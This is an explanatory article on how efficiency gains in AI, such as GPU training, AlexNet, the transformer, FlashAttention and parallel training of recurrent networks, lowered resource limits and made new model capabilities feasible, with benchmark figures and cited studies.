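# Efficiency Innovations That Unlocked New AI Capabilities

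## What efficiency, capability and feasibility mean here

An efficiency innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) lets a computer reach the same result with less arithmetic, memory, time or money. Engineers mostly introduce such changes to save money or time. But some came shortly before models that could do things no earlier model could, and it is not obvious why saving resources should have that effect.

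FlashAttention is a good example of the puzzle. This program computes attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. It computes the same mathematical function as the code it replaced, yet Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, credit it with "entirely new capabilities". Their main example is Path-X, a test in which a model receives a black-and-white image of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and must determine whether a path connects two points. Every earlier transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) had run out of memory on the 16,384 pixels or done no better than guessing. A transformer with FlashAttention answered 61.4% correctly.

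A transformer could now run exact attention on an input of that length, using the chips researchers had. The function stayed the same, so a better function cannot explain the new ability.

### Efficiency gain, capability and feasibility threshold

An efficiency gain is a change that gives the same result for less computation, memory, time or money. "The same result" can mean the same output, as with FlashAttention, or only the same score. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example of the second kind. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell partly because chips did more operations per dollar and partly because algorithms needed fewer operations. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines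 a narrower term, algorithmic efficiency, which covers the resources an algorithm uses to learn from data. The broader sense also includes the resources needed to run a finished model, which matter a good deal for chatbots and video generators.

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do at a useful level, as distinct from the resources it uses to do it. Pilz and colleagues separate capabilities from performance, which is a measurement such as a model's error in predicting the next word. Performance improves smoothly as developers spend more on training, but capabilities may arrive abruptly. For example, a model that gets steadily better at predicting the next word may at some point become able to solve coding problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines a capability as holding "in specific conditions". Those conditions can include time and hardware, so the boundary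 between capability and efficiency is open to dispute.

A feasibility threshold is the point at which a computation first fits a fixed limit. Suppose a program needs 120 gigabytes of memory and the machine has 80. Halving the requirement to 60 lets the program run. If the program had needed only 40, halving the requirement would have freed memory, but the program could already run.

Even where no threshold is involved, developers can use an efficiency gain in two ways. They can get the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes these as two readings of one graph. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect. New abilities at the frontier come through the second, when someone uses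 the saved computation for a larger model, a longer input or more attempts at a problem.

### Models, tokens and operations

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Language models read and write text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. English averages about 0.75 words per token, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, a technical guide from the storage company MinIO, so 64,000 tokens make a book of about 200 pages. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

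Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common estimate, which the chip company MatX takes from earlier work on how models scale, is six FLOPs per parameter per training token. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10²² FLOPs. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do almost 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, so one chip running at peak speed would take about 700 days.

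No program reaches that peak. Utilization is the share of it that a program achieves. At 50% utilization, the same run takes 1,400 chip-days, or about a day and a half on a thousand chips. MatX gives figures of around 70% for training and only 10% for inference, so better software can save a lot of money without changing the model.

### Why so many operations wait on memory

The low figure for inference comes from the way data moves inside a chip. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, performs many calculations in parallel. It has a large main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a small, much faster memory, called SRAM, next to the arithmetic units. On NVIDIA's A100, the chip that Dao and colleagues used, HBM holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. SRAM delivers around 19 terabytes per second but holds only about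 20 megabytes across the whole chip.

A kernel is a program that runs one operation on a GPU. It loads its inputs from HBM into SRAM, computes, and writes the result back to HBM. A model runs as a long series of kernels, and if each does only a little arithmetic on what it loads, the GPU spends most of its time moving data.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, turns this into a simple test. A job takes roughly the longer of two times: the number of operations divided by the arithmetic speed, or the number of bytes divided by the memory speed. An H100 does about 300 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so a job with fewer operations per byte than that is "memory-bound" and a job with more is "compute-bound". For example, multiplying two long lists of numbers element by element and adding up the products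 takes half an operation per byte, so it is memory-bound.

Generating text for a single user is almost as lopsided. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes. To generate each token, a single H100 has to read all the parameters, which takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, would take 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units sit idle nearly 99% of the time. Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With 16-bit numbers, arithmetic becomes the slower part at a batch of around 300 tokens.

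The number of operations can therefore be a poor guide to speed. In one test by Dao and colleagues, FlashAttention did more arithmetic than the standard code (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) but finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7 because it moved far less data. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the speed of language models depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Fetching data from a chip's main memory also uses roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory.

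The balance between arithmetic and memory speed varies from one chip to the next. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory speed, or about 210 operations per byte, a lower ratio than the H100's. In the 4-bit arithmetic that the company also offers for training, the ratio rises to about 1,800. Part of that increase arises because a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space, but the operations per number fetched still more than double.

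Other parts of the chip can also become the bottleneck. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, matrix arithmetic sped up much more than the units that compute exponentials, which attention requires. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that work outside the matrix multiplications then took up a substantial share of the time for attention, and that NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential units in the next version. An optimization that helps greatly on one generation of hardware may therefore help much less on another.

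### Attention and the KV cache

In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares each token's query with every token's key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. This gives each token information from the tokens most relevant to it. Because the model compares every token with every other, the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million comparisons, and one of 16,000 tokens needs 256 million. Standard code also writes the whole table of scores to HBM, so the memory it needs grows just as fast.

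When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and rereads them for every new token instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, MinIO puts its size at about 21 gigabytes for a single 64,000-token prompt.

### Four limits

A computation can be perfectly well defined and still be out of reach. Four kinds of limit account for most such cases:

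- Memory: a transformer with standard attention stops with an error when its table of scores no longer fits on the GPU.
- Total time or money: training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, by a figure that Pilz and colleagues cite.
- Delay per response: a model that draws a game world at 20 frames per second has 50 milliseconds for each frame.
- Available hardware: a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and does not fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, but at 4 bits it does, as the online textbook chapter *Inference Optimization* points out.

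Some of these limits are easier to get around than others. Budget limits are the most flexible, because they depend on what a particular laboratory can afford. Hardware limits also vary by owner. The 16-bit model is too large for someone with one GPU, but a company with a rack of them can easily split it across several. Programmers can often get around memory limits by spreading the data over more chips or computing some values twice, though this takes more time or money.

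A bigger budget does not always reduce delay. According to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, a language model can process a whole prompt in one parallel step, and the time this takes determines how long the user waits for the first token. The model must then generate its tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before. Extra chips can serve more users at once much more easily than they can speed up one user's answer.

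### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing innovations, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to get the same result without the innovation. Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOPs scores 60% on a test, and a new technique raises the score to 70% with the same compute. If reaching 70% without the technique would take 4 × 10²² FLOPs, the technique has a CEG of 4.

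The unit is useful, but each CEG applies to only one test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human examples and preferences, had a CEG of more than 3,900 for following instructions but produced no gain on many other language tests. A CEG also depends on scale, so a single figure for the transformer's gain means little without the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

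The measure hardly works for FlashAttention. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that counting FLOPs misses innovations that save time and energy without reducing arithmetic, and they name FlashAttention as an example. A more basic problem is that using a CEG means assuming the old method would have produced the same result with enough extra compute. That assumption fails at a threshold such as a memory limit, because a program that runs out of memory can't produce the result by running longer on the same chip.

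### Five questions for each case

Eight innovations fit, to varying degrees, the pattern of a saving followed by a new ability: training on graphics processors, the transformer, arithmetic with fewer bits per number, sparse mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their parameters for each token), FlashAttention, longer context windows, cheaper inference for models that reason at length, and fast image and video generation. The order alone does not show that the saving caused the ability, so the same five questions apply to each innovation.

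Three questions apply to each innovation. The first is what improved and by how much. A kernel that runs seven times faster may shorten a whole training run by much less, so it matters which of the two someone measured. The second is which limit the improvement removed. If the computation already fit on the available hardware, the innovation reduced the resources it needed, and any new ability has to come from how people used the resources they saved. The third is what models could do afterwards that they could not do before. Success on a task that models had previously failed, such as Path-X, answers this more clearly than a gain of a few points on a test they were already passing.

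Another question is what else the new ability needed. Pilz and colleagues caution that access to large amounts of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale also takes skilled researchers and enough data. The last question is whether the ability could have been reached another way. When FlashAttention appeared, researchers were already looking for alternatives to the transformer that could handle very long inputs. If another method would have produced the ability at about the same time, the innovation deserves credit for making it available sooner or with fewer resources, but not for making it possible.

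## Training neural networks on graphics processors

In the earliest case, the learning algorithm, backpropagation, was more than twenty years old before hardware was powerful enough to make good use of it. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the desired output, then adjusts the parameters layer by layer from the output back to the input. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks with several layers. For decades afterwards, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. Between about 2009 and 2012, several research groups moved training onto graphics processors.

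### Why training suits a GPU

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter (also called a weight), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. All the neurons in a layer can do this at once, so a program can treat the layer as one large matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons needs about 45 million multiplications per example, and none of them depends on the result of another. Backpropagation consists mostly of the same kind of arithmetic. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, also repeat a simple calculation over a large array, applying one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture.

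Drawing a picture on a screen is a similar job. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) explains that a GPU can process each pixel independently, and that a delay to one pixel does no harm if the whole frame arrives on time. GPU designers could therefore give up speed on single tasks to make room for many simple processing units. NVIDIA's GTX 280, a desktop graphics card, had 240 of them. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in a computer, had two or four far more complex cores.

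Software was also an obstacle. Programmers had to rewrite their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language similar to C. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes the earlier approach as hard to code and debug.

### From several weeks to a day

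Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The training method differs from backpropagation but relies on the same matrix multiplications. Recent networks at the time had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and Raina and colleagues wanted to train one with 100 million.

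Copying data limited the speedup from moving the arithmetic to a GPU. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which 0.5% was arithmetic and the rest was copying data between the computer's main memory and the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the parameters on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches.

"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) compared a GTX 280 GPU with a dual-core CPU. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast on a network with 0.6 million parameters and 72.6 times as fast on one with 45 million. Training the larger network on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. For a four-layer network with roughly 100 million parameters, the GPU cut training time from several weeks to around a day.

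Raina and colleagues measured only running time. Their results show that much larger networks had become practical to train, but not that those networks could do anything new.

### An old algorithm on handwritten digits

Cireşan and colleagues sought higher accuracy. Many researchers thought plain networks with many layers trained badly under backpropagation because the corrections shrink as they pass back through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether these networks just needed more training time. Finding out would have taken weeks or months on an ordinary machine.

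"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reported results for five plain neural networks on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks had two to nine hidden layers and were trained on a GTX 280, a graphics processor that ran the main training steps 40 times as fast as a CPU. The best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been about six months at one fortieth of the speed. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best previously published result, from a more complex method, was 0.39%.

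The speedup also depended on a supply of training data. Before each pass through the training set, the program slightly rotated, stretched or distorted every image, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues credit these changes with keeping a network of that size from fitting the training images too closely.

The network beat the previous record by only four digits in 10,000, on a task that computers could already do. Post offices were already using machines to read handwriting. The more interesting result is that a plain network with an old algorithm could outperform specialised designs once it had enough computation. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) combined several such networks and reduced the error to 0.31%.

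### AlexNet

Photographs were a harder test. ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built from web images, supplied an annual competition with about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. A variant of it won that year's competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.)

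Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. These were ordinary graphics cards, made years before NVIDIA added special units for low-precision arithmetic. The full network was too large for one card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the neurons on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on GPUs at the time and by how long they were willing to train.

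The two-card network reduced top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer. The lead over the runner-up was 11 points, so a network that fit in one card's memory would probably still have won.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve their results without further changes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that error rates on the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Better training methods also contributed, so the decline can't be attributed to hardware alone.

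### How many experiments fit in a year

The final training run took six days, but Hsu recounts that Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, until it beat its competitors. The speed of each run therefore limited how many designs he could try.

If a GPU is *s* times as fast as a CPU, a training run that takes six days on the GPU takes roughly 6*s* days on the CPU, so about 365 / (6*s*) consecutive CPU runs fit in a year.

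| Basis for the comparison | GPU advantage | One run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's two GPUs | none applied | 6 days | 61 |
| Lee and colleagues, tuned code for matrix multiplication and convolution | 2.8 to 4 times | 17 to 24 days | 15 to 22 |
| Raina and colleagues, locally connected networks | about 10 times | 60 days | 6 |
| Raina and colleagues, largest fully connected network | 72.6 times | 436 days | fewer than 1 |

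The tenfold figure from 2009 is a better guide to AlexNet than the other one because it comes from locally connected networks, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, as in convolutional layers. If each run had taken 60 days, as this figure suggests, Krizhevsky could still have trained the final network, but he could not have spent a year refining it in the same way. The estimate is crude because AlexNet ran on two newer cards and CPUs had also improved since 2009.

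The 72.6-fold speedup is probably due in part to a slow CPU program. Between the second and third of the four network sizes that Raina and colleagues timed, the number of parameters grew about ninefold. The GPU's running time grew roughly in proportion, by 7.5-fold, but the CPU's grew 31-fold.

Lee and colleagues at Intel argued that many studies had compared carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. After tuning both, they found that a GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a quad-core Intel chip across 14 types of calculation. The disagreement is especially large for convolution, for which Raina and colleagues reported a speedup of more than 100 over programs in C and Matlab, while Lee and colleagues measured 2.8.

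Intel sells CPUs, so it had a commercial interest in that result. Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing* pointed out that the comparison set an older graphics card against one of Intel's fastest desktop chips. The comparison also left out the time for copying data to the card. Still, the measurements make it hard to argue that AlexNet was impossible to train on CPUs. With well-tuned code, one run might have taken about three weeks.

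The remaining difference is the number of attempts. Sixty runs a year leave far more room for mistakes and failed ideas than fifteen or six. Faster computation can therefore lead to new results even if every individual run was already possible.

In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) shrank the ImageNet photographs to 128 pixels, which cut the training time of an AlexNet-like network to 24 hours on one GPU. They could then train dozens of variants, changing one design choice at a time. The smaller images lowered accuracy by about 6 points, but the three well-known networks they checked still ranked in the same order of accuracy.

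### What else AlexNet needed

Labelled data was essential, and fast hardware could not make up for a lack of it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a test of a network similar to AlexNet on Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 images. The network reached 46.5% accuracy when trained from scratch on up to 30 images per category, and 86.5% when trained first on ImageNet and then adapted. But the data can't explain AlexNet's lead over its rivals, because they had the same ImageNet photographs.

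AlexNet also used rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass the total on unchanged. The older tanh function flattens out for large inputs, which slows learning. On a smaller image collection, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times as fast as the same network with tanh. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older neurons. If the same factor held for AlexNet, a six-day training run would have taken about five weeks with tanh. So part of the speedup came from changing the network, not from the GPUs.

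Mishkin and colleagues later tested how much the choice of activation function mattered. Their AlexNet-like network labelled 47.1% of images correctly on the first guess with ReLUs. It managed 38.9% with no activation function, not much worse than with tanh, while a version with another older function, the sigmoid, never began to learn. All versions had the same training schedule, so the tanh network may have done worse partly because it learned more slowly. Batch normalization, a technique from 2015 that rescales the signals between layers, provided another solution. With it, the sigmoid network did better than the ReLU network did without it.

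Dropout, by contrast, roughly doubled the number of training steps. At each step, the program switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so that no neuron can rely too heavily on particular others. Without dropout, AlexNet learned the training images too closely and did worse on new ones, so Krizhevsky and colleagues used part of the time they had saved elsewhere to prevent this.

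### Other routes to the same scale

A large organisation could have found the computing power without GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* distinguishes "scaling out", or spreading the work over many machines, from "scaling up" with GPUs. Google scaled out in a project that ran on 16,000 processor cores, as Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes. A cluster of that size was well beyond the means of a graduate student with a home computer.

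Researchers could also have waited for faster hardware. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes three to five years. The wait might have been longer with CPUs alone, because individual cores had almost stopped getting faster and most further gains came from adding more cores, as Raina and colleagues noted.

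GPU training therefore brought AlexNet's result forward, perhaps by a few years, and put it within reach of a very small team. The result also depended on the learning algorithm, the labelled photographs and dropout, which did not come from GPU training. Sorting photographs into categories was not a new task, since the runner-up did it too, with more errors. The larger change was in the method researchers used. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

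## The transformer: processing all positions at once

Until 2017, the leading models for machine translation and language modelling were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. They therefore gave a GPU far fewer independent calculations to do at once than image networks like AlexNet did.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model that removed this dependence between positions. The transformer kept the chips busier and also gave better results for the same amount of arithmetic, two advantages that people often confuse.

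### Why a recurrent network has to wait

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t and h_{t−1} is the state after the previous token. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by a matrix, adds the input and applies tanh. The program must compute h_1 before h_2, and h_2 before h_3, so a text of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 steps in order, however many processors the chip has. The LSTM, a design from 1997, adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep. This helps it learn from longer texts, but the steps still have to happen in order.

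Programmers can give the chip more work by processing many texts side by side. For a state of *d* numbers, each step reads a matrix of *d*² entries, or 2*d*² bytes at 16 bits each, and does 2*d*² operations for every text in the batch. That is one operation per byte per text, so a batch of 32 texts does 32 operations per byte, about a tenth of what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Larger batches would help, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits their size when texts are long.

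If the matrix is small enough to stay on the chip, a program can avoid rereading it. But *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan et al., 2026) describes another problem with large states. Each part of the GPU computes part of the new state and needs the other parts' results for the next step. Standard code passes those results through main memory at every token.

Self-attention can process every position in a layer at once because it doesn't need a hidden state from the previous position. It computes the queries, keys and values for each position from the output of the layer below, which is already available for the whole text. During training, the correct text is known in advance, so the model can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in one pass. A mask prevents each prediction from using the token being predicted or any after it.

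The number of sequential steps now depends on the number of layers (six in each half of the original model), not on the length of the text. The program can also use each weight matrix for all positions at once. A single text of 2,048 tokens gives about 2,048 operations per byte of weights, far more than needed to keep the chip busy. These gains apply only to training and reading a prompt, since a transformer still writes one token at a time.

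Vaswani and colleagues compared how the computation required by different layers grows with the length of the text, *n*, and the size of each token's representation, *d*. For convolutional layers, *k* is the number of neighbouring tokens a filter covers.

| Layer type | Arithmetic | Steps in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | constant | constant |
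| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | constant | log_k *n* |

The smaller version of their model used *d* = 512. For a 50-token sentence, the formulas give about 1.3 million multiplications for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens. Beyond that, self-attention needs more arithmetic, reaching 32 times as much at 16,384 tokens, but it still takes fewer sequential steps, as it does at any length.

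The last column mainly concerns learning rather than speed. In a recurrent network, information from the first token must be preserved through every later update to reach the last token, and corrections during training travel back along the same path. Self-attention connects any two tokens directly. Vaswani and colleagues argued that these shorter paths make relationships between distant words easier to learn.

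### What the translation results measured

The main test was English-to-German translation, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches reference translations by humans. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models.

| Model | Type | BLEU | Estimated training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT + RL, ensemble | Recurrent | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
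| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | Convolutional | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | Self-attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Self-attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, and the big one trained for three and a half days on the same hardware. On English-to-German translation, the base model scored almost three BLEU points higher than a single model of GNMT, Google's recurrent system, with a seventh of the training compute.

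"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the FLOPs in this table by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the base model, 12 hours on eight chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Because a chip that spends half its time waiting adds as much to the total as a busy one, the column measures chip time rather than operations performed. A low figure can therefore mean high utilization, good results per operation, or both.

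Parallel training can't explain the whole of the transformer's lead, because it was already available without self-attention in 2017. ConvS2S, a convolutional network, could also process all positions at once, and it scored slightly higher than GNMT with less than half the training compute. The base transformer scored two points higher than ConvS2S with about a third of its compute.

Machines could already translate, but the transformer did it better. With little adjustment, it also learned to analyse English grammar from only 40,000 example sentences. Earlier recurrent models had done poorly with so little data. The larger changes came when developers trained much bigger transformers. Mishra and colleagues note that the design now supports models with hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters.

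### Better results per operation

Gundlach and colleagues measured the FLOPs of each training run directly, so their comparison leaves out utilization. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, in pieces of 128 tokens. They then fitted a curve to each model's loss, its error in predicting the next token:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 19% for the transformer and about 14% for the LSTM.

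The gap in compute between the two designs widens with scale because their exponents differ. This is why it rose from 7.9 times at a modest level of quality to 29 times at a higher one. Based on the curves, the gap was about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of 352 times between the LSTM and a 2017-style transformer whose size and data set were chosen using the 2020 "Kaplan" scaling rules, which later work corrected.

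The 352 figure is an extrapolation to a budget more than ten thousand times the largest in the experiment. To test how much such estimates depend on the difference between the two exponents, Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in each direction while holding the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Their estimate of total algorithmic progress by 2023, in which the 352 is the largest factor, then ranged from 485 to almost 36,000 times. The evidence that the gap grows is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might perform better, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

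None of these figures account for differences in utilization. If an LSTM needs 29 times as many operations and the chip runs it at half the utilization, training takes 58 times as long.

Other estimates of the transformer's gain measure different things. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate it at 20 to 50 times, using the training compute figures that Vaswani and colleagues published. Both ends of that range come from comparisons with an ensemble of ConvS2S models, so the range measures the advantage in chip time over several convolutional networks and is little evidence of the gain over recurrent ones.

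Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024) fitted a statistical model to results from 103 transformers and 127 other language models. They estimated a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to this study, but the closest number in it is 61, which Ho and colleagues quote from earlier work by Hernandez and Brown on English–French translation. The 7.2 estimate rests on the assumption that the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale, so the statistical model can't detect an advantage that grows much with compute.

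Ho and colleagues add that even their figure may understate the transformer's importance if the design made it easier to use large amounts of compute well. They attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to more parameters, and about a fifth to better algorithms.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute, and that its advantage grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from token to token, therefore don't all share the plain LSTM's poor performance per operation.

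### Training a recurrent network in parallel

If sequential training was what held recurrent networks back, removing that obstacle should make them competitive. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple on versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated network.

Their method relies on an algorithm from the 1980s called a parallel scan, which works on linear steps. Suppose one step turns a number *h* into 2*h* + 1 and the next turns *h* into 3*h* + 2. Together they turn *h* into 3(2*h* + 1) + 2, or 6*h* + 5, which is again a multiplication and an addition. A program can therefore merge many pairs of steps at the same time, then keep merging the results in the same way until it has every state. For 2,048 tokens, this takes 11 rounds.

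Mamba, a family of recurrent models introduced in 2023, uses a linear update for this reason. The update can depend on the current token, but it only multiplies the old state and adds to it. In an LSTM or a GRU, the old state passes through functions such as tanh, so two steps cannot be combined into a single step of the same form.

Danieli and colleagues get around this with Newton's method, which solves a difficult equation through a series of linear approximations. They treat all the states as unknowns and solve for them together:

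1. Guess every state at once, as if each token were the first in the text.
2. Check each guess against the one before it. The error at position t is r_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) − h_t.
3. Work out how a small change in each old state would affect the next one. A matrix called the Jacobian, J_t, holds these effects.
4. Find the corrections from δ_t = J_t δ_{t−1} + r_t. This recurrence is linear, so a parallel scan can solve it.
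5. Add the corrections to the guesses and return to step 2.

Three repetitions were enough for the networks they tested. For 2,048 tokens, that means 33 rounds of merging instead of 2,048 steps. Each round involves more arithmetic, but the GPU can do it in parallel. The method ran the recurrent cells up to 665 times as fast as simple sequential code. That figure covers only the recurrent part of the network, and faster sequential programs exist.

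To make this practical, Danieli and colleagues had to make the networks' state matrices diagonal, so that each number in the state depends directly only on its own previous value. With a state of 1,000 numbers, a full Jacobian has a million entries for every token, and multiplying two of them takes a billion multiplications. With diagonal matrices, both numbers fall to about a thousand for the GRU and a few thousand for the LSTM. The numbers in a state no longer mix within the recurrent cell, so later layers have to combine them.

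The modified networks, called ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, were trained alongside a transformer and Mamba2 at four sizes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| Parameters | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
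| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

In the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the plain LSTM fell further behind the transformer as compute grew. ParaLSTM performed worse than the transformer at 400 million parameters but slightly better at 7 billion. It was still slower to train, taking 715 milliseconds per step compared with 520 for the 7-billion-parameter transformer.

These results support the view that parallel training mattered more than attention, at least for predicting the next token. Two recurrent networks and Mamba2 reached a perplexity close to or better than the transformer's. But ParaLSTM differs from a 2017 LSTM in more than its faster training program. Besides the diagonal matrices, it has the layer structure of a modern transformer and a short convolution and gating step borrowed from Mamba.

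Perplexity can also hide specific weaknesses. When Mishra and colleagues tested nonlinear recurrent networks with small states on finding information in a text, the networks scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and a similar linear model, Gated DeltaNet, probably because a small state has to compress everything the network has read. Attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token in its KV cache, an advantage that doesn't depend on how fast the model trains.

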